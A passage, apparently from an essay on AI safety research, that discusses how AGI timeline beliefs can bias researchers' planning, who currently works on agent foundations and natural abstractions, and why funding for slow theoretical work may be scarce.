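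People who reason this way can persuade themselves to plan for whichever future makes their favourite work look important. They can also choose drastic actions that make sense only if AGI is very near and do lasting damage if it is not. Benson-Tilsen avoided one version of the first mistake by stating that the hopelessness of a five-year deadline did not make it less likely.

### Who does the theoretical work now

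*Natural abstractions*, a page in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers work on these foundations. It names Wentworth, Lorell, Eisenstat and Paul Colognese. The work it lists includes a theory of concepts by Eisenstat and research by Garrabrant and others on how causes at different levels of description fit together. Eisenstat and Garrabrant are members of the new agent foundations team at Resolution, so the subject overlaps with what remains of MIRI's programme.

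Wentworth now expects to rely mainly on himself and Lorell. In 2024 they estimated they needed to become three or four times as productive to be on course. He thought working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive, and considered another gain of that size plausible but not easy.

Benson-Tilsen blamed part of the shortage on expectations about money. He argued that people think nobody will pay for slow projects, so they don't propose them, and that funders see few good proposals but don't mind because they expect AGI soon. If he is right, a funder who waits for good proposals will not learn how many researchers would do this work if paid.
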